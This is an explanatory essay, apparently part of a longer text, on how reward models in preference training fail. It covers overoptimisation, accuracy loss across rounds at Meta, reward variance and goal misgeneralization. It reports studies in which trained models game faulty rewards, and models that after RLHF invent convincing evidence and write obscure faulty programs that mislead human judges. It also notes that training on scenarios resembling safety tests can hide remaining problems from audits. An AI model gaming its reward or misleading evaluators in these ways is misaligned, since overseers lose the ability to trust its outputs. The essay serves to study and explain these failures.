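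In one example, a user says that getting drunk makes them feel better. One reply suggests breathing exercises instead, and the other expresses happiness that the user enjoys drinking. The reward model ranked the first reply higher, but it ranked the second higher after both were reworded. A cruder edit added a warning to the better reply and a sentence calling the worse one "helpful and safe". This also produced reversals, though a reader might reasonably give some weight to a warning.

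The study found flips in two recent, highly rated reward models from the Skywork series. It attributes them to features that predict preferences in the training data but easily fail when the wording changes. Because the study searched for edits that cause flips and analysed the ones that worked, its results show that such edits exist but not how often ordinary rewording would cause a flip.

Wu and colleagues give a better idea of how common the problem is, because they chose their edits without reference to any particular model. They applied 28 kinds of edit, from extra spaces around punctuation to paraphrases and misleading comments in program code. All the leading models they tested lost accuracy, and some edits pushed accuracy below chance. The ordinary reward model that ranked first on the original test lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits.

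Reward models can also generalize broadly from a small dataset, which helps only if they have learned the right preference. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 pairs in which the preferred response gave plausible but harmful advice. The preference for harm carried over to open-ended questions on general subjects. A control trained on a harmless preference about politeness showed no such effect.

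### Why selection favours overestimated responses

Training the policy makes high-scoring responses more likely, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overestimates it. Training therefore favours overestimates over underestimates, which would largely cancel out if the reward model's errors were random and the policy ignored the scores.

Suppose the score is the true quality plus an independent error, each with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. The errors of 16 candidate responses average out to zero. But the highest-scoring candidate has an average score of about 2.5, of which only half is quality and the other half is error. Picking by true quality would have given 1.77 instead of 1.25. In general, if quality and error are independent and normally distributed around zero:

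expected quality = score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

Under these assumptions, a higher score still means higher expected quality, so selecting high-scoring responses improves quality, but by less than the scores suggest. Quality falls only if the errors are systematically larger among the responses that score best.

The two-feature model makes errors like the one in this example. Suppose the policy answers a hard question hesitantly but correctly half the time, and confidently but wrongly the other half. Human judgement and the reward model both give these answers an average of 1, but the reward model scores the wrong answer one point higher than the right one. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, that advantage is enough to make the policy give the wrong answer almost every time. The reward model's average score rises to 1.5, while the average by human judgement falls almost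 to zero. The KL divergence is only 0.69 nats, because the original policy already gave the wrong answer half the time.

In *overoptimisation*, the reward model's score keeps rising while true quality falls. In *Lecture 9*, Lambert distinguishes this from ordinary overfitting, in which a model improves on its training examples but gets worse on held-out ones. An overoptimised policy can score better on held-out prompts too, because the reward model makes the same mistake there.

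A second reward model may not reveal the problem either. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained two reward models on separate halves of their comparisons and used only one to train the policy. The two models' scores diverged as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this gap may understate the problem because both models were pretrained on the same data. In the two-feature example, confidence and correctness coincide in both halves, so both models could make the same error and give no gap in scores.

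### The 2022 study of overoptimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this decline systematically, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring it with people would have taken an enormous number of judgements, so they used a *gold reward model* with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimized a policy against a smaller model's score and used the gold model to track the policy's true quality.

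The compared responses came from the policy before it was optimized, so the data covered the starting policy well. The decline came later, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

The study used two methods of optimization. *Best-of-n* draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters. The other method was reinforcement learning. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas described the change in the gold score:

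- Best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)
- Reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and come from fitting the data. Quality rises while the a term dominates, then falls as the b term takes over. For best-of-n, quality peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, quality would peak at about 6 nats and be back where it started at 25. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it also predicted results up to n = 60,000, which corresponds to about 10 nats.

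Gao and colleagues attribute the slower-than-expected rise mainly to ordinary selection of random errors. They attribute the eventual fall mainly to extrapolation, since the b term shrank steadily as reward models got larger. This explanation fits the curves, but the experiment did not test the two causes separately.

A KL penalty stopped the policy earlier without improving the gold score at a given distance, although the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings. Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach a similar result, so a KL limit chosen for one method does not carry over to the other.

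More comparisons helped only above a threshold of about 2,000, below which reward models of every size performed little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to it. Gao and colleagues did not find a simple formula for the effect of data size.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also uses its reinforcement learning formula, d(a − b log d), to estimate the value of repeated rounds. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k and the constants stay the same, the final gold score would be b × d × log k higher than after a single round. New rounds would then reduce the loss from extrapolation but leave the a term unchanged. This estimate was calculated rather than tested by experiment, and it assumes that distances add up across rounds.

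### What later studies changed

The main limitation of the 2022 study was that its gold model can't reproduce every quirk of human judgement. Eisenstein and colleagues trained their reward models on human preferences for two of their three tasks and still found overoptimisation, although they too used larger models to evaluate the final policies.

The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. Correcting for length changed the balance between quality and KL divergence but did not stop quality from declining.

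Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supplied the missing formula for data size. They prove that, in a simplified model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. The smaller of the two sets the limit. A policy with a small K can't make full use of the data, while one with a K far above log M has room to exploit errors that the data can't correct. The permitted divergence should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the dataset's size.

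They tested the effect of M, the number of comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They measured the peak gold score for each dataset size, and the formula explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in those scores. For the smallest reward model, plain log M fitted about equally well, so the evidence that gains grow slowly is stronger than the evidence for the square root. If gains were exactly proportional to √(log M), increasing M from 600 to 300,000 would raise them by only about 40%.

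This rate applies to comparisons of responses from one fixed policy. The proof also assumes that the developer chooses which responses to compare without knowing anything about their quality, and that the quality of one response carries no information about another's. Aouad and colleagues leave open how quickly gains would grow if developers used earlier results to choose the next comparisons.

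## How much accuracy is lost from one round to the next

When a new policy replaces an old one, the reward model trained on the old policy's responses becomes less accurate. Meta's Llama 2 team wrote in 2023 that accuracy can fall quickly unless the reward model is trained on the latest model's responses. The team therefore gathered new comparisons from the newest versions before each round of tuning. Their third version, fine-tuned only on the best samples from the second, got worse at writing rhyming poems, so for later versions they also included top samples from all earlier ones.

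Meta's later work on its social chat characters gives figures for how large the loss can be in a real product.

### Four batches of comparisons

Nie and colleagues retrained their reward model as new batches of comparisons arrived, using all the data collected so far. They tested four successive reward models, dated from September to December 2024, on all four batches. Each batch contained static and interactive comparisons. In static comparisons, annotators read an existing conversation and compared possible final replies. In interactive comparisons, they chatted with a character and compared two replies at each turn.

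The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each reward model ranked the same way as the annotators, with static comparisons first and interactive ones second. Guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model's latest data | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5 / 60.8 | 57.2 / 50.3 | 55.8 / 50.0 | 57.5 / 51.3 |
| October | 71.5 / 63.4 | 72.1 / 64.4 | 55.7 / 51.0 | 55.5 / 52.1 |
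| November | 73.2 / 64.5 | 74.3 / 62.4 | 72.5 / 62.8 | 61.9 / 54.6 |
| December | 74.2 / 64.4 | 73.5 / 63.1 | 75.4 / 64.8 | 74.2 / 66.9 |

The September reward model was 22.5 points more accurate than guessing on its own static comparisons but only 7.2 points more accurate on October's, so it lost about two thirds of its advantage in under a month. It lost nearly all of its advantage on interactive comparisons.

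A fall like this could simply mean that the later comparisons were harder because both replies had improved. In the Llama 2 project, the share of near-ties, which annotators marked "negligibly better" or unsure, grew sharply over time. The project's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the clearest pairs, 67.5% and 60.9% of the two middle grades, and 54.7% of the near-ties. If the four grades were equally common, its average accuracy would be about 66%. If their shares were 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from clearest pairs to near-ties, the average would drop to about 62%, even though accuracy within each grade stayed the same.

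Harder comparisons can't explain most of the fall at Meta, however. On the October static comparisons, accuracy was 57.2% before the reward model had trained on that batch and 72.1% afterwards. The comparisons and labels were the same both times, so the 15-point difference must come from what the reward model had learned. Having more data overall probably doesn't explain it, since accuracy on the September batch hardly changed. Accuracy on the November and December batches rose similarly, by 17 and 12 points.

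Training on new batches also did little harm to accuracy on old ones. The largest drop was two points, on October's interactive comparisons, and the final reward model was more accurate on the September batch than the September model was.

### What else changed between the batches

The accuracies in the table don't fit a steady drift in the policy very well. If the policy had moved a little further away each month, the September reward model should have become a little less accurate each month. Instead, its static accuracy dropped once and then stayed between 55% and 58%. Adding the October comparisons should also have helped with November's, since October's policy was closer to November's, but the October model did no better there than the September one. The first sign of carry-over is the November model's 61.9% accuracy on the December batch. Nie and colleagues conclude that each batch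 contained fairly distinct preferences.

Several things besides the generator could have made the batches differ. Meta released a new version of the characters between each batch date and the next. The 30 September version also let characters send images without being asked, so the largest fall in accuracy coincided with a change to the product. User prompts and the annotators' questions changed too, although the team says it kept the guidelines as consistent as it could. Many replies came from a pool of models or from rewriting, so even a perfectly matched batch would not have measured the newest policy alone.

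The labels are also noisy, as Nie and colleagues showed by having three annotators judge each pair in a separate sample. Training a reward model on one randomly chosen label per pair raised its accuracy only from 59.0% to 60.2% when they tested it against single labels, but from 66.8% to 71.0% when they tested it on pairs where all three annotators agreed. Unanimous pairs are probably easier too, so noise may not account for the whole difference between these gains.

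Noise of this kind hides losses as well as gains. If a share ε of the labels is wrong at random, then

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy.

With a quarter of the labels wrong, a fall in true accuracy from 80% to 60% would be measured as a fall from 65% to 55%. The real losses at Meta may therefore be larger than those in the table. The production data aren't enough to determine how much of these losses the generator caused.

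### Changing only the generator

A smaller experiment comes much closer to an answer. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) kept the prompts and the labeller (a gold reward model) fixed and varied only the source of the responses. Some pairs came from the policy they planned to train, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the others came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the two.

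| Share of prompts with the policy's own responses | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A reward model trained only on other models' responses reached 76.2% accuracy on similar data but 58.7% on the policy's own responses, a gap of 17.5 points. A reward model trained entirely on the policy's responses still reached only 66.0% on them, so roughly 10 of the 17.5 points reflect harder comparisons, perhaps because two replies from the same small model tend to be close in quality. The other 7.3 points come from training on other models' responses instead of the policy's.

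The researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller policy, a different gold model and different initial fine-tuning. Accuracy fell by 7 to 14 points across the four set-ups. That is a substantial loss for a reward model whose accuracy is around 66% to 70% at best, and only the generator had changed. Meta's losses of 12 to 17 points on static comparisons are somewhat larger, as one would expect if prompts and annotators had also shifted, but the two projects are too different to subtract one figure from the other.

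A reward model trained on mixed data, with half the prompts from each source, recovered nearly three quarters of the lost accuracy on the policy's responses and remained almost as accurate on the other models' responses. This agrees with Meta's experience that new batches can be added to old ones without much conflict.

### Version 12

Lower accuracy matters because developers train the next policy against the reward model's scores. Meta's twelfth version shows what can go wrong. Its developers measured progress by the *win rate*, which is how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the previous version's on the same prompt. They also ran week-long A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the new version or the current one and compare their behaviour.

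These tests measured *engagement breadth* (how regularly people used the characters during the week) and *engagement depth* (how much they used them, if they used them at all). Both are the company's targets. They don't measure whether people benefited, since someone may spend longer with a chatbot because it is good company or because it flatters them.

The results for the eight versions after the public launch were as follows:

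| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
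| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user traffic but was the only version that reduced engagement depth. The reduction's 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 5.6%, so the harm was probably real but may have been slight. Nie and colleagues attribute the reduction to overoptimisation, meaning that training had pushed the policy towards replies on which the reward model was unreliable. The dates fit this explanation. Version 12 came out a week after the November batch, so its reward model was almost certainly no newer than November's. On the December comparisons, which followed the release, November's model scored only 61.9% and 54.6%.

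Version 12's failure could have other causes. The team cites it as one reason not to reward a policy directly for predicted user reactions, such as a thumbs up. People often give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, when both sides are exchanging pleasantries, so a model that predicts thumbs-ups can come to reward flattery. If version 12's training relied on such predictions, they may have caused the failure, rather than outdated comparisons.

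Nie and colleagues also report that emoji use rose sharply in versions 11 and 12, and that they changed the annotation guidelines and the data to reduce it. In their detailed results, however, emojis appeared in 15.9% of version 11's replies and 16.7% of version 12's, less often than in version 10 (20.2%) or the first version (27.8%). The discrepancy may come from different sets of prompts, but the reported rise is weak evidence about what went wrong.

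After version 12, the team decided to keep win rates below 65% and aim for about 60%. They say that versions 13 to 15 kept to this limit, but version 14 reached 68.1% on user traffic and had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 also exceeded 65% and did well. A high win rate can mean that the policy has exploited the reward model or that it has really improved, and one failure isn't enough to determine the win rate at which exploitation takes over. The gap between the two win rates distinguishes version 12 more clearly. It was 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version, so the team now also treats a wide gap as a warning.

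### Old prompts and recent ones

Nie and colleagues at Meta tested the effect of a shift in prompts alone. They trained the same starting model twice with reinforcement learning, once on prompts from the latest version's traffic and once on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the model trained on recent prompts had 10.6% more engagement depth and 1.6% more breadth than the other. For comparison, version 10 as a whole, including its new image feature, raised depth by 3.8%.

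The policy wrote its own replies in both cases, and only the conversations it was replying to differed. An earlier model had written the character's side of those conversations. With older prompts, the policy was trained on conversations that it would no longer have. The reward model may also have scored replies more accurately in recent conversations, and the test can't separate these two effects.

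In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text before the reward model scored it, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They explain that the policy imitates the style of the earlier turns in a conversation. Because those turns come from old conversations used as prompts, fresh comparisons and a corrected reward model would not fix this.

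### High accuracy and poor training

So far, this section has used accuracy to measure what a reward model loses. Two studies show that a more accurate reward model often doesn't train a better policy, although developers care about accuracy because they expect it to improve the policy.

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder successor to the RewardBench test and checked whether its scores predict success in training. They used each of 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Tulu 3 8B SFT is an open model that had learned from written examples but not yet from preferences. It averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before PPO.

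Some of the reward models did not match the policy. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Two others started from Tulu but were trained only on Skywork comparisons, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO. The table leaves out three deliberately bad reward models.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched (9 models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
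| Different starting model (3) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Different prompts (2) | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The matched reward models improved the policy by 5.4 to 6.6 points. Those from a different starting model improved it by only 0.4 to 2.3 points, although they had the highest benchmark scores. Those with different prompts improved it by 2.9 to 4.4 points. Among the matched models, a gap of nearly 19 points in benchmark scores had almost no effect on how much the policy improved.

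The starting model still has an effect when the comparisons are the same. One Llama-based reward model and two Tulu-based ones were trained on identical data, with the same learning rate and number of passes. The Llama-based model scored about nine or ten points higher on the benchmark, but the policy trained with it scored 56.4, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 for the policies trained with the Tulu-based models. The mismatch was limited, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct derive from the same pretrained model and differ only in their later training.

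In the best-of-16 column, the reward models picked the best of 16 responses that the Tulu policy had written, and the Llama-based ones did better than all the others. They could evidently recognize good answers from this policy, at least on the test questions, yet they failed to train it well. Malik and colleagues confirmed the gap with a weaker KL penalty but did not establish its cause. These reward models may have been accurate on the starting policy's responses and become less accurate as the policy moved away from those responses.

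The result for different prompts may also have a second cause. The Tulu comparisons included responses from the policy itself, but the Skywork comparisons were not deliberately matched to the policy in this way, so the reward models trained only on Skywork data faced unfamiliar responses as well as unfamiliar prompts.

### Whether the scores differ enough to learn from

Another possible cause is the size of the differences between a reward model's scores. Razin and colleagues point out that accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while reinforcement learning also depends on how much higher. They measure this with *reward variance*, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt.

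Suppose a policy gives response A with probability p and response B otherwise, and their scores differ by Δ. When training raises the log-odds of A, the average score rises at a rate of

p × (1 − p) × Δ,

and the reward variance is

p × (1 − p) × Δ².

Both are close to zero if the scores are nearly equal or if the policy almost always gives the same response. In either case, training has little to work with, even if the reward model ranks A and B correctly. Razin and colleagues prove for language models in general that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to

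(reward variance)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer.

To test the idea, they multiplied the gold model's scores by 0.001 for half the prompts, which produced a reward model that ranked every pair correctly but had little variance. In their main experiment, this perfectly accurate model improved the policy more slowly than much less accurate ones did. Over roughly the first pass through the prompts, one of the ordinary reward models even worked better than the gold model. The advantage didn't last, because true quality under the ordinary reward models levelled off sooner and could then decline. Reward models that were accurate on other models' responses but not on the policy's own tended to work poorly for training the policy.

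Variance is not a reliable guide by itself either. Across the six reward models in the main experiment, its correlation with the improvement in true quality halfway through the first pass was 0.83, while the correlations for accuracy were negative. But one of the six was the artificial model, which was designed to have this effect, and the correlation for variance was only 0.26 to 0.41 in the other set-ups. A combination of variance and accuracy was usually a better guide. A policy learns quickly from a reward model with high variance and low accuracy, but it may learn the wrong thing. In a test of four public reward models, the least accurate one had the highest variance for every policy and always produced the largest gain in its own score, but it never produced the largest gain in true quality.

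Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so it can change between rounds even if the reward model stays the same. Razin and colleagues made a comparison that resembles such a change. They applied the four public reward models to two versions of Llama 3.2 1B, one they had fine-tuned on written responses and one that had gone through Meta's full instruction training.

| Public reward model | Accuracy, fine-tuned → instruct | Reward variance, fine-tuned → instruct | Gain in true quality, fine-tuned → instruct |
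|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 71.6% → 73.1% | 0.50 → 0.26 | 0.28 → 0.11 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 73.7% → 75.8% | 0.56 → 0.32 | 0.28 → 0.12 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 73.7% → 75.1% | 0.60 → 0.30 | 0.32 → 0.10 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 67.6% → 64.7% | 0.64 → 0.34 | 0.27 → 0.10 |

Three of the four reward models were slightly more accurate on the instruct model's responses, but the variance of their rewards had fallen by almost half, and training improved the policy by little more than a third as much. A developer who checked only accuracy would have judged them still fit for use. Lower variance may explain only part of the smaller improvement, because the instruct model was probably better to begin with and had less room to improve.

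Nie and colleagues at Meta use the same quantity to choose prompts, favouring those on which the policy's replies receive widely differing scores. They first considered picking the prompts with the lowest average scores, assuming these were the hardest. But scores for different prompts aren't comparable, and long conversations scored lower regardless of quality, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations. Prompts with a wide spread of scores give the policy more to learn from, but the spread doesn't show that the reward model has ranked the replies correctly.

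## When a coverage gap becomes misgeneralization

A reward model that has lost accuracy may only slow training or make the policy's answers somewhat worse. Misgeneralization is a more specific failure. Researchers first demonstrated it in video games, where a system's goal is easier to see than in text.

### The coin and the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training, but the researchers then moved it to random places. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the far end. Getting the coin and moving right had earned the same reward in every training level, and the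 agent had learned to move right. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent kept going through it all 114 times it got that far.

This can be hard to see from a success rate. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the difference may only reflect better skill at avoiding monsters and lava. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent scored almost the same as before.

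Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization as an agent keeping its capabilities in new conditions but earning little reward, because it appears to pursue a different goal. Shah and colleagues extend the definition to any learning system. They add that the system must be capable of the intended goal, meaning that a better prompt or a little more training would be enough for it to pursue that goal. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so the system need not represent a goal internally or want anything.

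New conditions can also result from the agent's own success. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent collects apples for reward and shields for protection against monsters. During training, episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were nearly always present, so shields were useful. In 200-step episodes, the agent often destroyed all the monsters but kept collecting shields, and collected fewer apples as a result. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't make this mistake. Similarly, in preference training, a policy that improves stops producing the kind of responses that judges compared.

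### The argument in four premises

The case that preference training can go wrong in the same way rests on four premises:

1. Comparisons leave the reward undetermined for behaviours they don't cover.
2. Training moves the policy into some of those behaviours.
3. Checks drawn from the old round can't show the error.
4. The result is a competent, stable, unintended behaviour and not just worse output.

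### What the comparisons leave open

As in the earlier example of correct and confident answers, several rewards can fit the same choices. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learns to book flights from a customer who has twice chosen a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. She likes low prices and daytime travel, but a reward that penalizes stops and favours expensive night flights fits her choices equally well.

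Most people would guess that the customer prefers low prices, and a pretrained language model might guess so too. This is a serious objection, because pretraining exposes a model to a great deal of text about what people want, so it may fill the gaps sensibly even where judges have given no feedback. Researchers at Anthropic found that it can. They trained models first on a specification of the models' intended behaviour and then on simple single-turn conversations, and the improvement carried over to complex tests in which the model worked as a company's email agent.

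A coverage gap therefore doesn't have to do any harm. But the model's behavior in the gap depends on its prior rather than on the preference judgements, and a prior can also lead to bad behavior. The reward models discussed earlier inherited different values from Gemma and Llama even though both had started from extensive pretraining.

A simple model from Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, shows how much the starting point can matter. They treat a policy as a mixture of several fixed ways of behaving. Behaviour i has a weight wᵢ and earns an average reward rᵢ on the training tasks. Reinforcement learning then changes the logarithm of each weight, before rescaling, at a rate of

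wᵢ × (rᵢ − average reward of the mixture).

Behaviours that earn less than the best one die out. If two behaviours tie for the highest reward, the one with the larger weight grows faster, so its lead increases. So if an intended and an unintended goal fit the feedback equally well, training in this model favours whichever was more likely at the start.

### How the policy gets there

According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, a policy moving away from the judged responses may discover styles, lengths, formats and loopholes that were rare in the comparisons.

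The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but a small move may be enough to cause misgeneralization. In the earlier example of confident wrong answers, the policy moved only 0.69 nats. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) explains why such small distances can matter. If two responses have nearly equal rewards, a tiny error in the reward can change which one is best, and a policy that only maximizes reward will then switch completely.

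Suppose a sound answer and a flawed one deserve the same score, the reference policy gives each half the time, and the reward model overrates the flawed one by 0.05 points. With no penalty, the best policy always gives the flawed answer. With a KL penalty of β = 0.1, it does so 62% of the time, and with β = 0.01, 99% of the time. Xu proves that an entropy bonus, a related term that rewards randomness, removes the sudden jump but makes behaviour less decisive. A KL penalty thus makes the change gradual, but a developer who lowers β to get more improvement also makes the policy more sensitive to small errors.

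The penalty also applies only to the prompts used in training. If users bring a new kind of task, the policy can produce responses that the preference data doesn't cover, even if its parameters haven't changed.

### What the old checks miss

Held-out comparisons from the old round have the same gaps as its training data, but most developers also test the current model. These tests can catch problems that the held-out comparisons miss, as Meta's A/B test of version 12 did.

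A test of the current model can detect misgeneralization only if it includes a situation where the intended and unintended goals lead to different behaviour. The CoinRun agent could have played thousands of new levels without showing which goal it had learned, as long as the coin stayed at the end.

Barzdukas and colleagues built a language model with this property. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. "Alice" answered correctly if the prompt was labelled A and refused if it was labelled B. "Bob" did the opposite. At first the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A, rewarding only correct answers. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%, but accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero, a drop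 that a developer testing only with label A would have missed.

The same thing can happen with realistic safety tests. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic models on scenarios that resembled their misalignment tests. The models did better on those tests but not on a broader automated audit, and the researchers warn that such training makes remaining problems harder to detect. The third premise therefore holds for old checks and for new ones that resemble the training data closely enough.

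### Competent behaviour or broken output

In many failures on unfamiliar inputs, the model simply stops acting competently. When Shah and colleagues flipped one agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. A language model may likewise produce repetitive or unreadable text, which developers will notice quickly. If most coverage gaps ended this way, they would be only a nuisance.

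Some evidence suggests that behaviour outside the training data can be orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects in mazes, such as a red cross or a black ring. Each agent pursued either a single goal or two goals in succession. They then let the agents choose between pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that had never appeared in training, and gave each object a single score for each agent. For new pairs, these scores correctly predicted 89.73% of the time which object the agent would reach more often. Training had not required such consistent preferences. Agents also kept some of their attraction to features of the first goal after training on the second, so a later stage of training doesn't necessarily erase what an earlier one taught.

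Barzdukas and colleagues' model stayed competent as well. It scored 63% on questions labelled A, close to the original Gemma model's 65.1%. They built another model whose tasks were dated 2024 to 2027. After training on 2025 tasks, it underperformed on those from 2026 and 2027, and further training on 2026 tasks didn't improve its performance on 2027 tasks.

This premise nevertheless has the weakest support of the four. Brown and Young studied small agents in mazes. Barzdukas and colleagues taught their model to refuse before they began reinforcement learning, so training only had to select a behaviour that was already there. Shah and colleagues say that many of their examples were built to show the effect and reveal little about how common it is. The evidence supports saying that the result can be a competent unintended behaviour, but the premise claims more.

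The distinction between competent and broken behaviour also affects which remedies work. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of the world and a learned reward. A better world model should reduce clumsy mistakes, but it also makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal if the reward is biased.

### Similar failures with different causes

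An overoptimised policy might write gibberish or bluff consistently, but only the consistent bluffing would count as misgeneralization. Misgeneralization can also occur without overoptimisation of a faulty score, as it did in CoinRun, where the reward was exactly what the designers intended.

Misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from a misspecified reward. According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy that exploits a misspecified reward still scores highly on it, while a misgeneralizing policy scores poorly on the training reward. By that criterion, a language model that scores highly on a faulty reward model looks like a case of misspecification. Shah and colleagues instead distinguish the two by whether the feedback was incorrect or merely incomplete. The reward model's scores were incorrect, but the judges' comparisons may have been only incomplete.

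Both descriptions are reasonable, and which one fits depends on what counts as the feedback. The four premises treat the comparisons as the feedback. On that reading, the reward model misgeneralizes first, and the policy then learns that error. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that a system can also have a bad specification and misgeneralize at the same time.

Sometimes the judges misinterpret what they see. Casper and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged flat images of a three-dimensional scene to train a simulated robotic hand to grasp an object. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because from that angle it appeared to be reaching for the object.

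Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this effect in text. One task was to answer questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and argue for the answer. The other was to write computer programs. The researchers hired people to check the outputs before and after preference training, allowing three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Correctness barely changed, but people approved more of the outputs and made more mistakes:

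| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the judges wrote.

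The programming experiment used no preference data, so a coverage gap in that data can't explain the result. The researchers chose a fixed rule as the reward because it resembled how people check programs. If asked for new judgements under the same time limit, the same people would have approved many of the faulty programs. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, the models did become more correct, and they misled people far less often.

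The two question-answering results are harder to interpret. The reward models had learned from answers by other writers and other models, so a shift in the generator may have contributed to the results. But people's approval also rose, which shows that human judges shared at least some of the reward models' mistakes.

### A test for the cause

Developers can tell these causes apart by collecting a modest number of new labels from both careful judges (experts with enough time and the means to check facts) and ordinary judges working under the usual conditions. Both groups should label outputs from the current policy and relabel some old pairs.

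| Finding | What to suspect |
|---|---|
| On new outputs, both groups of judges disagree with the reward model | Distribution shift |
| On new outputs, ordinary judges agree with the reward model but careful ones don't | The judges |
| On old pairs, the new labels differ from the original ones | The guidelines, or the people applying them |
| On new outputs, the reward model agrees with careful judges that the behaviour is bad | Another reward, or situations that training left out |

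Distribution shift is a fair conclusion only if the reward model agreed with careful judges on the old outputs. If it didn't, the reward model was inaccurate from the beginning. More than one row can apply, and random disagreement between judges will make all of them harder to tell apart.

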